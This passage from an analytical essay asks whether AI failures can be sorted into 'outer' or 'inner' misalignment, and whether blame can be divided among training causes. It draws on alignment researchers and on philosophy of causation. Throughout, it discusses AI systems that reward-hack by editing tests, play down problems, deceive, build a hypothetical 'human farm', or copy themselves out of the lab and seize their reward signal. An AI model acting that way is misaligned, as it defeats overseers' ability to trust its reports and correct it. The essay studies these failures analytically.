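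On this view, both versions of the quiz are outer failures, because the farm-building assistant earned every reward that training offered. CoinRun, the standard example of an inner failure, also becomes outer, because running right scored perfectly in training. Even deceptive alignment is outer if the deceptive system scores as well as an honest one. Only a system that exploits weaknesses in the training algorithm itself still counts as inner. Wentworth compares this to gene variants that bias which copy a parent passes on, and so can spread even if they somewhat reduce the organism's reproduction.

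A critic objected that training never matches deployment exactly, so practically every problem after release would count as an outer one under this definition. Wentworth answered that the two environments needn't be identical, and that part of the outer problem is choosing a training procedure that copes with the differences.

Evan Hubinger, whose 2019 paper introduced the terms, replied in the same discussion that his definition concerned only the reward function. A reward function is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, would be aligned. The unlimited data includes everything the model will meet after deployment. A deceptive model has to misbehave somewhere, but it would have met that situation in training and received less reward for misbehaving. The optimal model is therefore not deceptive, and Hubinger concludes that deception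 is always an inner failure. Wentworth had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same assumption of perfect optimisation.

Another participant explained why Hubinger needs the unlimited data. In the participant's example, a reward function gives an agent 100 points for stepping into lava, but there is no lava in training. After deployment, the agent finds some and walks in. If we judge the reward function only by the training situations, it encouraged nothing bad, so it counts as outer aligned. The agent did what the reward function favours, so it counts as inner aligned, even though it burns.

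But "unlimited data" is hard to define. Wentworth gives the example of a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. With unlimited data, identical scans would come from both patients with cancer and patients without it, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to be certain. The system can do no better than give the more common answer for each scan. If the proportions are different after deployment, the best answer in training may be the wrong one, however much data there was. Hubinger therefore specified that, in reinforcement learning, a model has to be optimal for the situations it will actually encounter. Wentworth accepted this definition as valid but doubted that "inner alignment" was a useful term when no inner optimizer need be involved.

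The difficulty with the farms also arises under Hubinger's definition. To decide whether the assistant's reward function was outer aligned, we have to know what reward it gives for a forced merge, and the programmers never said.

In an update to his post, Wentworth concluded that the disagreement had mostly been about where to put generalisation. He restated his argument to say that outer alignment, no generalisation error and full optimisation together give an aligned system. Hubinger agreed that his own concept of outer alignment excludes generalisation error by definition.

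Wentworth and Hubinger can agree about everything that happened in CoinRun and still label it differently, because Wentworth counts the training situations as part of the objective and Hubinger doesn't. Moving the coin around fixed the failure, so an investigator would want the label to identify the choice of training levels. Neither definition separates that choice from other possible causes. Wentworth groups it with a badly written reward under "outer", while Hubinger leaves it outside that category, along with the learner's inductive bias. A developer who reads that a failure was "outer" can't tell whether to rewrite the reward or collect different data without knowing whose definition the investigator used.

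### Reward as a chisel

Wentworth and Hubinger both judge a system against what its reward function favours. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner argues that this is the wrong comparison because a reward function needn't express a goal.

Turner starts with what reward does mechanically. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, if a robot gets a reward for putting away trash, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to strengthen whatever computations led it to do so. The network doesn't receive the reward function as input. Someone could overwrite the reward function after each adjustment and restore it before the next, and the trained network would be the same. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to resemble the statue it shapes.

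A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws and doesn't want the dog to care about them permanently. The treat is useful because of what it helps the dog learn next. The treats would fail a test of whether they expressed the trainer's goal, even though the training worked.

Turner also describes an agent that learns to find gold coins in mazes. Its trainer watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the agent seems to have reached the coin. An agent could also earn this reward by touching some other metal disk, or by covering the glass with a screen that shows a convincing fake. But if the agent learns to want only gold coins, the trainer has the intended agent, even though the reward was exploitable and the agent doesn't pursue it. Turner showed Hubinger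 a dialogue containing this example. Hubinger called it a reasonable representation of his current view, though he expected that in practice one would need more reward data to rule out things like silver coins.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. Human brains produce reward, for instance when we eat sugar, but people don't simply pursue whatever triggers it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising his future reward. If such values grew out of reward without matching it, then a mismatch between a system's goals and its reward can't be a fault in itself. Turner guesses that this is about one bit of evidence against the outer and inner framing, enough to roughly double one's odds against it. A modest estimate is probably appropriate, because AI systems learn differently from people.

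If Turner is right, an investigator of the farms should ask which adjustments built the computations that later produced them, rather than whether the assistant adopted the programmers' objective. This is much closer to a question about causes, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' definition of a stage as a set of updates to the weights, but it is also much harder to answer. A reader of Turner's post accepted his account but drew a gloomier conclusion from it, that if developers can't infer a system's goals from its reward, they have less control over those goals than they thought.

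The simpler picture sometimes works. Turner accepts that a developer training a chess program should reward it for winning and not worry about which habits each reward creates. He cites Rohin Shah's comparison, in which "training makes systems score well" is like Newtonian mechanics, and the idea that rewards chisel habits into a system is like quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. By this comparison, researchers may use the outer and inner vocabulary as an approximation, as long as they notice when it fails.

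Whether trained systems pursue reward is partly an empirical question, and some newer work suggests that they may. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems often write the expected test answers into their code or play down problems in order to score well. It describes this misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to a motivation to do well in training and evaluations. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning would favour reasoning about reward over habits that merely happen to earn it. In the model, more varied training favours such reasoning, and enough variety can make it win even if it was very unlikely at the start. The paper's main hypothesis still needs testing on real systems. Whatever the results, Turner's point still holds that nothing in the training algorithm guarantees that a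 system will want its reward. But if some systems do come to want it, comparing their goals with their reward is informative again for those systems.

Hubinger has conceded part of the criticism. In a remark that Turner quotes, he says the "biggest mistake" in the terminology was the assumption that developers should build an aligned model by finding a reward function that expresses what they want and then producing a model that optimises it.

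### A defence for feedback on outward behaviour

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible future AI that would learn roughly as the brain does, thinks the distinction is sound under one condition. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an observer could see, meaning the system's actions and the state of the world. Rewards for winning at chess or balancing a pole are behaviorist, and he says almost all the rewards in the research literature are too.

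With rewards like these, outer misalignment has a fairly plain definition, which Byrnes repeats in *Reward Function Design* (2025). It occurs when the reward function gives positive reward for behaviour that is immediately contrary to what the programmer wanted, or negative reward for behaviour the programmer did want. One of his examples is a reward for passing tests when the system can replace the tests with code that always passes. The February case would therefore be outer misalignment, because the practice tasks rewarded the system for editing tests.

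Byrnes's account of inner misalignment concerns a system with a learned estimate of future reward, like the critic in CoinRun. The system uses this estimate to choose between plans, because the reward arrives only after it has acted. The estimate is least reliable for new kinds of plan. A bad reward will correct it afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was for the system to copy itself out of the laboratory. Byrnes finds the clearest examples in people, many of whom avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brain's reward circuitry would respond strongly to it. Their choice follows the learned estimate rather than the reward the drug would produce. This is good for the person, but the designer of a reward function would worry about an agent that can act against it in this way.

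Under this test, both versions of the quiz are cases of inner misalignment, because the assistant was never rewarded in training for doing something the programmers didn't want. The assistant's reasons don't affect the result, so the extra detail in the long version can't change it. Nobody has to decide what reward a forced merge would have received, either.

Shah replied to a defence of this kind that it amounts to sorting by feedback with the lenient definition of "good". He agreed that this gives consistent answers, but objected that most failures will be a complicated mix. Byrnes himself describes one. Developers penalise lying but miss some lies, so in practice they penalise getting caught. Rewarding the lies they miss is an outer failure. Byrnes expects the system to learn from this that it benefits from breaking rules when nobody notices, and then to do much worse things that no one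 had ever rewarded. That last step is generalisation, although it started from the faulty rewards.

The test also needs facts that people outside a company rarely have. After OpenAI's model o3 became known for lying and cheating, many people called this "reward hacking", and Byrnes, in *steve2152's Shortform*, asked why. He defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in training through strategies that the people who set up the reward didn't want. By that definition, calling o3's behavior reward hacking is a claim about what its training rewarded, and a record of the model cheating a user isn't enough to establish that claim.

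The distinction between inner and outer failures is harder to draw when the reward depends on what a system is thinking. Suppose the developers of the pull-request assistant had a tool that could read its internal computations, and they lowered the reward whenever the tool detected an intention to deceive. If the tool missed the plan to build farms, the reward would be wrong, and a textbook inner failure would now count as an outer one. Byrnes accepts that the categories sometimes break down in such cases. He also believes that behaviorist rewards, which don't depend on what the system is thinking, will always lead to badly misaligned systems if AI becomes capable enough, and that rewards that do are the only hope. So the distinction is clearest for a kind of training that he wants developers to give up. This matters less to someone investigating a present-day failure, because nearly all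 current rewards are behaviorist.

Byrnes describes another case where the distinction between inner and outer misalignment is misleading. A capable system might consider taking control of its own reward signal and setting it as high as possible. If its estimate of future reward is perfectly accurate, it will rate this plan highly. The developers want it to rate the plan poorly, but that would require an inaccurate estimate, which counts as inner misalignment. Byrnes suggests setting the distinction aside here and asking whether each update brings the system's estimate closer to what the designers intended.

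### Using the terms for plans

Shah still sees uses for the distinction. He thinks CoastRunners and CoinRun fit the two categories cleanly, and he doesn't object to calling a training algorithm the outer optimizer and a planning network it produces the inner one. He advises researchers to stop sorting arbitrary failures and to use the distinction to organise future work.

In a plan of this kind, the developers first decide what good feedback is, then build a process that gives such feedback on any situation and action. Next, they search for new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix what they find by adding those situations to the training or by changing the network's design. Building the feedback process is roughly outer alignment, and the search is roughly inner alignment, but which one a task belongs to still depends on the definition of good feedback. If the definition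 covers the system's reasons, then checking its reasoning for deception is part of building the feedback process, although researchers have traditionally called that an inner problem. This does no harm in a plan, because the developers chose the definition at the start and do the checking under either name.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses the terms in much the same way. In an interview that Turner quotes, Christiano says he doesn't think one can look at a system and point to an outer part and an inner part. He mostly uses the words for a two-step strategy: write an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that adopts it. Turner doubts that either step is necessary or feasible, but this objection is about how to build AI, not about what went wrong with a particular system.

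Shah would rather avoid the two words even for plans, because they seem to mislead people. He prefers to talk about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what the model knows that the people overseeing it don't. The company with the February bug could describe its problem in those terms. Its scoring procedure had no record of whether the assistant had edited a test, and its demonstrations never included a bug the assistant failed to fix. Engineers could check both statements against the training records and fix either problem.

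## When causes act together, can responsibility be divided among them?

Suppose the company checks its training records and confirms that the scoring procedure gave edited tests full marks and that the demonstrations never included a bug the assistant couldn't fix. The team behind each fault wants to know how much of the February failure it caused. There are several ways to calculate a split such as "60% scoring, 40% demonstrations", but they give different answers because such a split has a clear meaning only when causes combine in a particular way.

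### Bricks, mortar and forces

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic argument about dividing responsibility among causes in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He separates two problems. In the first, an investigator has to find out which of two alternative causes produced a case. For example, a patient's disorder may come from two copies of a rare harmful gene, or from the environment acting together with many ordinary genes of small effect, and the two may need different treatment. In the second, all the causes acted in every case, and the investigator wants to divide the result among them. Lewontin thinks the old dispute over "nature versus nurture" arose because people confused these problems.

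Lewontin's example of a fair division is two men who lay bricks for a wall. We can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin finds it even more absurd to ask how much of a plant's height comes from its fertiliser and how much from its water.

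Classifying a failure such as the human farms as either outer or inner misalignment can involve the same confusion, because it treats causes that act together as alternatives.

Responsibility can be divided between causes in at least one case from physics. The philosopher Elliott Sober opens his 1988 paper *Apportioning causal responsibility* by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, and he notes that this is a sensible question in classical physics. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. The two calculations are independent, and the forces add. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared, and electricity alone by 1 in the same direction, the total is 4 and gravity accounts for three-quarters of it.

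When two people lay bricks or two forces push an object, the result can be divided between them because their contributions share a unit and neither depends on the other. A company can give training faults a shared unit by measuring how much each one changes the assistant's rate of misbehavior. Independence is harder to achieve, because the effect of a reward depends on what the model already tends to do.

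### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company trains four versions of its coding assistant and measures how often each one edits a test to make it pass. Two versions have a flawed reward, and two have a bad pretraining prior, meaning pretraining left them expecting programmers to loosen tests.

| | Good prior | Bad prior |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reward | 2% | 6% |
| Flawed reward | 10% | 60% |

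The released assistant has both faults. Fixing only its reward would lower the rate from 60% to 6%, a drop of 54 percentage points. Fixing only its prior instead would lower the rate to 10%, a drop of 50 points. The two drops add up to 104 points, but the faults together raised the rate by only 58. If each team is responsible for the drop its repair would produce, the reward team caused 93% of the rise and the pretraining team caused 86%.

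The sum is too large because it counts some failures twice. Suppose all four versions face the same 100 sessions, and adding a fault never prevents an edit. Two sessions go wrong with neither fault. The flawed reward alone adds eight more, and the bad prior alone adds four. So at most 14 of the 60 bad sessions would have gone wrong without the combination, and at least 46 needed both faults. Either repair would prevent those 46, so both teams count them among the failures they would prevent. There is no meaningful answer to which fault contributed more to any one of these sessions, because both were necessary.

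Responsibility would have been easy to divide if the version with both faults had edited tests 14% of the time. The reward would then have added 8 percentage points and the prior 4, whichever fault the company fixed first, so two-thirds of the rise could have been attributed to the reward.

Whether effects add also depends on the scale. The flawed reward alone multiplies the rate by five, and the bad prior alone by three. If the two together had produced a rate of 30%, the faults would count as independent when measured in multiples, since 2% × 5 × 3 is 30%, but as interacting when measured in percentage points, since adding their effects gives only 14%. At 60%, they interact on both scales.

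### Comparing many models

Scientists often try to get around the problem by studying a population instead of a single case. They ask how much of the variation in the population goes with differences in each cause. This is the analysis of variance, which Lewontin writes as

$$Y - m = (G - m) + (E - m) + GE + e$$

For plants, *Y* is one plant's height and *m* is the average height in the population. *G* is the average height of plants with the same genes, and *E* is the average height of plants in the same environment. *GE* is the part of the difference that is specific to this combination of genes and environment, and *e* covers chance and measurement error.

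Lewontin objects that the result depends on which plants are in the population. An auditor who compared many assistants like the four in the table would have the same problem. Suppose that flawed rewards are equally common among assistants with good and bad priors. In an industry where 90% of assistants have a bad prior, those with a flawed reward will edit tests 49.4 percentage points more often than the rest. In an industry where only 10% have a bad prior, the gap will be 12.6 points. The auditor would report that the reward matters much more in the first industry, although a flawed reward has the same effect on assistants with the same prior in both.

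Removing one source of variation can also increase the total. In a population with equal numbers of all four versions, the variance of the rates (their average squared distance from the mean) is about 555. If every assistant had the bad prior, differences in the prior would no longer contribute to the variance, but it would rise to 729 because the reward makes a much bigger difference to models with that prior. Lewontin makes this point with hypothetical genotypes that respond differently to temperature.

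Lewontin is most concerned about people who treat such figures as a guide to what will help. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that goes with genetic differences. It can be 100% in a population even though a simple change in the environment would alter the trait completely. Otherwise, he points out, nobody could cure an inborn error of metabolism. Similarly, if every company used the same reward and granted the same permissions, all the variation in test editing between their assistants might come from pretraining, but making the test folder read-only would still stop the edits.

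Lewontin allows an exception when the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The effects of genotype and environment then add, and the analysis of variance does measure how the causes work. But he warns against assuming this, because a study that covers a narrow range of conditions will usually underestimate the interaction between them. He reproduces data on the survival of fruit fly larvae from different genetic lines at three temperatures. A few lines did badly at every temperature, but most responded differently from one another, and their ranking changed with the temperature.

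In his view, scientists should study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The four rates in the invented example are a small table of this kind.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors. The invented example has the same weakness, because "bad prior" names a difference between two versions of the assistant, and an engineer would still have to find the documents or design choices that produced it. This makes the investigation harder, but it doesn't make the percentages any more meaningful.

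The philosopher Robert Northcott's view is closer to Lewontin's. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), he says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, though one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. In a later paper, he argues that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool even for comparing their responsibility for that variation.

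### The Shapley value

Game theory has a rule, the Shapley value, that always produces a division, however much the causes interact. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, according to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008), and economists use it to divide what several players earn by cooperating. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes a player's value as the amount the player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random.

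To apply the rule to causes, we add them one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one contributes when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(B_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i)\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of causes, *B*ᵢ is the set of causes before cause *i* in a given order, and *v* is how much a set of causes raises the rate.

The invented example has two possible orders. If the flawed reward comes first, it raises the rate from 2% to 10%, or 8 points. If it comes after the bad prior, it raises the rate from 6% to 60%, or 54 points. Its average is 31 points. The prior adds 4 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, for an average of 27. The two averages add up to 58 points, the full rise from 2% to 60%. In effect, each fault's share is the points it adds alone plus half of the remaining 46.

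There is a good argument for this rule. It is the only one that meets four conditions, all of which sound fair:

- The shares add up to the whole.
- Two causes that always contribute the same amount get equal shares.
- A cause that never contributes anything gets nothing.
- If we add two outcomes together, such as edited tests and false reports of success, each cause's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

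The Shapley value is a reasonable choice for a company that wants percentages. But simple averaging also gives the number 31. In a population with equal numbers of all four versions, the average rate of editing tests is 35% among assistants with the flawed reward and 4% among the others, a difference of 31 points. With two causes, then, the Shapley value is the difference the auditor would find in one particular population, so it is open to Lewontin's objection that the result depends on the population.

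### What counts as one cause?

The four conditions determine how responsibility is divided only after someone has listed the causes. Suppose an engineer points out that the bad prior consists of two things: pretraining data that contains loosened tests, and an inductive bias that makes the model pick up the habit from such data. Suppose also that neither has any effect without the other. Listing them as separate causes changes none of the four measured rates.

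There are now three causes and six possible orders. The reward adds 54 points in the two orders where both parts of the prior are already present and 8 points in the other four, so its share falls to (4 × 8 + 2 × 54) / 6, or about 23.3 points. The data and the inductive bias get about 17.3 each. Together, these two parts of the prior now get 34.7 points, more than the reward, which had the larger share before.

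The pretraining team could answer by splitting the reward into two parts in the same way. One is a scoring rule that checks only whether tests pass, and the other is a set of practice tasks in which the assistant can edit the tests.

| How the company lists the causes | Total for the reward | Total for the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and prior each as one cause | 31 | 27 |
| Prior in two parts | 23.3 | 34.7 |
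| Reward in two parts | 38.7 | 19.3 |
| Both in two parts | 31 | 27 |

Someone who wanted to clear the reward team could keep splitting the prior into more parts. With nine necessary parts, the reward's share falls to 12.6 points, and it approaches 8 as the list gets longer. Each necessary part gets an equal share of the 46 points, so a fault receives more of them when people describe it in more detail.

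One possible remedy is to divide responsibility in two steps, first between the reward and the prior, then between the data and the inductive bias within the prior. The reward still gets 31 points, and the data and the inductive bias get 13.5 each. But the company has to choose the groups. If it follows Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper and groups the reward with the data as training inputs, the inductive bias gets 25 points instead of 13.5. Researchers already disagree about whether data belongs with the reward, so the remedy moves the dispute to the choice of groups.

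Training also has a fixed order, with pretraining always before reinforcement learning, while the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. If the company counts only the actual order, the prior gets 4 points and the flawed reward gets 54, because the whole interaction counts toward the reward, which came last. Counting repairs in the same order gives the prior the larger share, since fixing it first removes 50 points and fixing the reward afterwards removes only 8.

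The impossible order doesn't prevent the company from calculating the Shapley value. The calculation needs only the four rates, and the company can train all four versions with their stages in the normal order, though deciding what should replace a removed stage is difficult. One reason for giving the two orders equal weight is that players could join a randomly formed coalition in any order. That reason doesn't apply to a model's training, however, so the equal weights are just a convention.

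### When either cause would have been enough

The opposite problem arises when either of two causes is enough to produce the full effect. Suppose that some of the company's demonstrations show programmers editing tests, and that the reward also gives edited tests full marks. In this second invented case, the rate is 2% with neither fault, 60% with either one alone, and 60% with both.

Removing only one mistake now would not lower the rate of test editing, so by the simple counterfactual test neither mistake caused the rise. Each team can correctly say that the assistant would have edited just as many tests without that team's mistake. But together the two mistakes raised the rate by 58 points, so the counterfactual test gives the wrong answer here.

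In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) deal with this problem by changing the test. They represent a situation as a set of variables and equations. Each equation states how one variable depends on others, and therefore how it would change if someone changed them. In one of their examples, two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. In the "disjunctive" version, either match is enough to burn down the forest, and in the "conjunctive" version it takes both.

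In simplified form, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, both the event and the outcome must have happened. Second, the outcome must depend on the event under some setting of the other variables, which may differ from the real one. This setting must not interfere with the way the event really produced the outcome, so the outcome must still occur in it if the event does. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause of a fire.

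To test the first match in the disjunctive version, we imagine that the second arsonist dropped no match. The first match still burns the forest. If we take away the first match too, the forest survives, so the first match was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second. In the conjunctive version, the fire already depends on each match, so we don't need to imagine the other arsonist acting differently. Both matches are therefore causes in both versions. So are both of the company's faults, which means neither team can use the other's mistake as an excuse.

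This account has changed several times. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) added information about what normally happens, to repair what Halpern called a serious defect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) presents a stricter version, in which many things we would ordinarily call causes are only parts of causes. This version lets us hold other events fixed only as they actually were, so the disjunctive fire doesn't depend on either match alone, and the cause is the pair. On this version, each team's fault was part of the cause of the rise, but that doesn't excuse any team.

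### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern extend the account from a yes-or-no answer to a number. If *A* is a cause of *B*, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before *B* depended on *A*. If *A* isn't a cause of *B*, its degree is 0.

Their main example is an election between two candidates. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. If the winner gets 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. The Shapley value gives different results for these cases. For the elections, the last column of this table shows each victory divided among the people who voted for the winner.

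| Case | Would removing one cause change the outcome? | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matches, both necessary | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two matches, either sufficient | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Election won 6–5 | Yes | 1 | 1/6 |
| Election won 11–0 | No | 1/6 | 1/11 |

The degrees of responsibility often add up to more than 1. In the 6–5 election, for example, they add up to 6. They measure how close each cause came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They aren't shares of a total, so a company can't turn them into percentages of a failure.

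The Shapley shares do add up to 1, but they are the same for the fire that needs both matches and the fire that needs only one. Stopping one arsonist prevents the first fire, but someone has to stop both to prevent the second. Likewise, a company that learned only that its reward and its demonstrations each caused half of the rise wouldn't know whether it had to fix one or both.

Degrees of responsibility also depend less on how people list the causes. If an edit needed both the flawed reward and the bad prior, the reward has degree 1, and it keeps that degree when the engineer splits the prior into two necessary parts. But each part also has degree 1, so the measure doesn't rank the causes. The reward's degree can still change when the causes are alternatives. If the company's faulty demonstrations came in two batches, each enough to teach the habit, the reward would have degree 1/3 instead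 of 1/2.

In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch collapses because it can bear only 999 pounds. Either load alone would have been safe, so by their rule each person has a degree of responsibility of 1, although the paper gives 1/2, apparently by mistake. Many people would hold the first person more responsible, and Chockler and Halpern suggest giving the causes weights to reflect this. Garbage can be weighted by the pound, but there is no comparable scale for weighing a reward against a pretraining prior.

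People seem to judge responsibility roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of players counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted people's judgements of responsibility better than either the simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far off each player's count was. This supports the measure as a description of human judgement, but human judgement may not be a good guide to what happened inside a training run.

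All these results depend on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a man with lung cancer. If an investigator's model has no variable for smoking, smoking can't be identified as a cause. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model represents the world better. In the February case, an engineer who treats write permission as part of the background has ruled it out as a cause before calculating anything.

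Adding detail to a model can also change whether an event counts as a cause. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Both throws are causes if the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, but only Suzy's is a cause if the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle.

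Training could work like this too. The company's demonstrations come before its reinforcement learning, and they might teach test editing so thoroughly that the flawed reward doesn't increase it further. The demonstrations would then be like Suzy's rock and the reward like Billy's. The final rates would be the same as if both stages had contributed, so the company would have to test a copy of the model saved between the two stages to tell the difference.

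Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility: blame also depends on what someone knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a firm that sells a base model may not know what reward its customers will use. Its degree of blame depends on which rewards it thought likely or, as a lawyer might argue, should have thought likely. Two firms could therefore make the same causal contribution and deserve different amounts of blame.

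American courts don't always need to divide responsibility either. Chockler and Halpern cite a legal principle that a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and Billy has no money. Under joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

The argument against dividing responsibility shows only that no percentage split is uniquely correct when causes interact, because the result depends on how people list, group and order the causes. The flawed reward and the bad prior were still both causes of the 58-point rise on every one of these accounts, and splitting the prior into data and inductive bias doesn't change that. The company can also answer its practical questions without dividing responsibility. The table of four rates shows that fixing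 the reward alone would bring test editing down to 6%, fixing the prior alone would bring it down to 10%, and fixing both would bring it down to 2%.

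## Is there a principled way to name a main cause?

A company that gives up on assigning each cause a percentage may still want to name a main cause. People do this when they blame a match for a fire, although the fire also needed oxygen. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* defines an AI failure as outer if incorrect training rewards were its primary cause, and as inner if inductive biases were.

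Ngo chose this definition to avoid the difficulty that the human farms raise, since it depends only on the rewards a system actually received and how the system generalised from them. He expects rewards to be the main cause more often when the new situation resembles training, and inductive biases when it is very different.

### Counting corrections

Ngo's test for "primary" is how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. He gives no formula, but one way to write the idea is

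$$k=\min_{r'}\{\text{number of scores that differ between } r \text{ and } r' \;:\; p(r')\le \varepsilon\}$$

Here *r* is the list of scores the company gave in training, and *r*′ is a changed list. *p*(*r*′) is how often a system trained on the changed list misbehaves, and ε is the highest rate the company will accept. If *k* is small, the failure is clearly outer. If *k* is very large, or no changed list brings the rate down to ε, the failure is clearly inner.

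Rohin Shah thinks this way of sorting failures is better than the others, because it is meant for cases where the feedback was slightly wrong and the system also generalised badly. But he objects that it is hard to make precise, since there is often no single root cause.

The formula gives a number even when a failure has several causes, so in that sense it avoids Shah's objection. But the number doesn't establish which cause is primary. The invented assistant with a flawed reward and a bad pretraining prior edits tests in 60% of sessions. Suppose that changing 300 of its 10,000 practice scores would have given it a sound reward and lowered the rate to 6%. The failure then looks outer, because a small correction has a large effect. If removing 500 files from the pretraining corpus would also have lowered the rate to 10%, an engineer could call the corpus the primary cause on the same grounds.

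We can't use Ngo's measure to decide which of them is right, because it counts only changes to rewards, and there is no common unit for comparing 300 scores with 500 files. The measure ranks failures by how easily better rewards would have prevented them, but doesn't rank the causes of any one failure.

The measure attributes to inductive biases whatever the rewards can't explain. It therefore counts CoinRun, where the reward was already right, as a clear case of strong inductive bias, even though varying the coin's position fixed the failure. Ngo acknowledges that people often use "inductive biases" to cover everything that affects generalisation. A failure that is "inner" in this sense may still be one that the developers could have prevented with slightly different data.

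The result also depends on ε. If the company accepts a rate of 6%, the invented assistant's failure takes 300 corrections and is outer. If the company accepts only 5%, and the sound reward is the best it can write, no list of scores is good enough and the same failure is inner.

Timing matters too. Ngo considers systems that keep learning after release, whose goals may by then be so fixed that many penalties don't remove them. He is willing to call a failure outer misalignment if a better reward earlier in training would easily have prevented it. He sees no need to draw a line between goals that take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates to change. For people who want a line, he borrows Paul Christiano's test of whether better feedback could have changed the system's goals before it caused a catastrophe.

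This treats "outer" as a matter of degree, as Ngo does elsewhere in writing that misaligned goals are an outer failure "to the extent that" different rewards could have prevented them. Shah's objection has less force against this version, which doesn't need a single root cause, but this version also no longer identifies a main cause.

### Repairs in practice and in principle

Smith (2001), in *A Disease by any Other Name*, examines a similar test from medicine, which counts a disease as genetic if changing the genes is the best way to control it. The test could refer to what doctors can do in practice or to what someone could do in principle. When Smith was writing, no gene therapy of the relevant kind had succeeded in a clinical trial, so on the practical reading there were very poor grounds for calling any disease genetic. In principle, a sufficiently advanced physician could treat any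 disease by changing either the patient's genes or the patient's environment, so every disease would be both genetic and environmental.

Even the practical reading can give different answers for the same disease. Smith imagines that people with cystic fibrosis can choose between an expensive, risky gene therapy and a cheap inhaler whose effects wear off. If the best treatment is the one the patient prefers, cystic fibrosis is a genetic disease for patients who prefer the gene therapy but not for those who prefer the inhaler.

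Ngo accepts this relativity. Some speculative proposals suggest rewarding activity inside a network as well as behaviour. If developers learn to do this, they will be able to prevent more failures by changing the reward, so more failures will count as outer. Ngo considers this an advantage, because outer failures are easier to understand and turning an inner failure into an outer one is a step towards fixing it.

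That is a good defence of the measure as a guide to repairs, but the measure has an odd consequence as an account of what caused a past failure. If someone invented a reliable way to read a network's intentions, a failure that counts as inner today would count as outer, even though the training that produced it had not changed.

### The match and the oxygen

Philosophers call the choice of one cause among many "causal selection". Smith credits Germund Hesslow with separating it from "causal connection", the problem of finding which factors were causes. Knowing all the causes doesn't settle which one to select. If an alien physician could trace every step that led to a patient's cancer, down to the subatomic particles, we would still want to know which step to cite as the explanation. Likewise, a company with a perfect record of every update to its model's weights would still want to know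 which one to cite as the explanation for the model's misalignment.

John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that people singled out one of them capriciously. But people's choices follow a pattern. In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall (2015) gives the example of a fire in a factory that workers normally keep free of oxygen, where people would cite the oxygen as the cause.

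Which cause we name depends on which cases we compare. A barn contains oxygen every day, so oxygen can't explain why it burned today and not yesterday, whereas the match can. In the factory, sparks may be common and oxygen is what's new. According to *Comments on Hesslow's 'What is a Genetic Disease?'*, Hesslow's main conclusion is that the importance we give to genes or environment depends on our choice of "causal field", roughly the range of cases we have in mind. The commentator agrees, and warns that a doctor who looks only at the gene may miss a way to prevent the disease by removing something in the environment.

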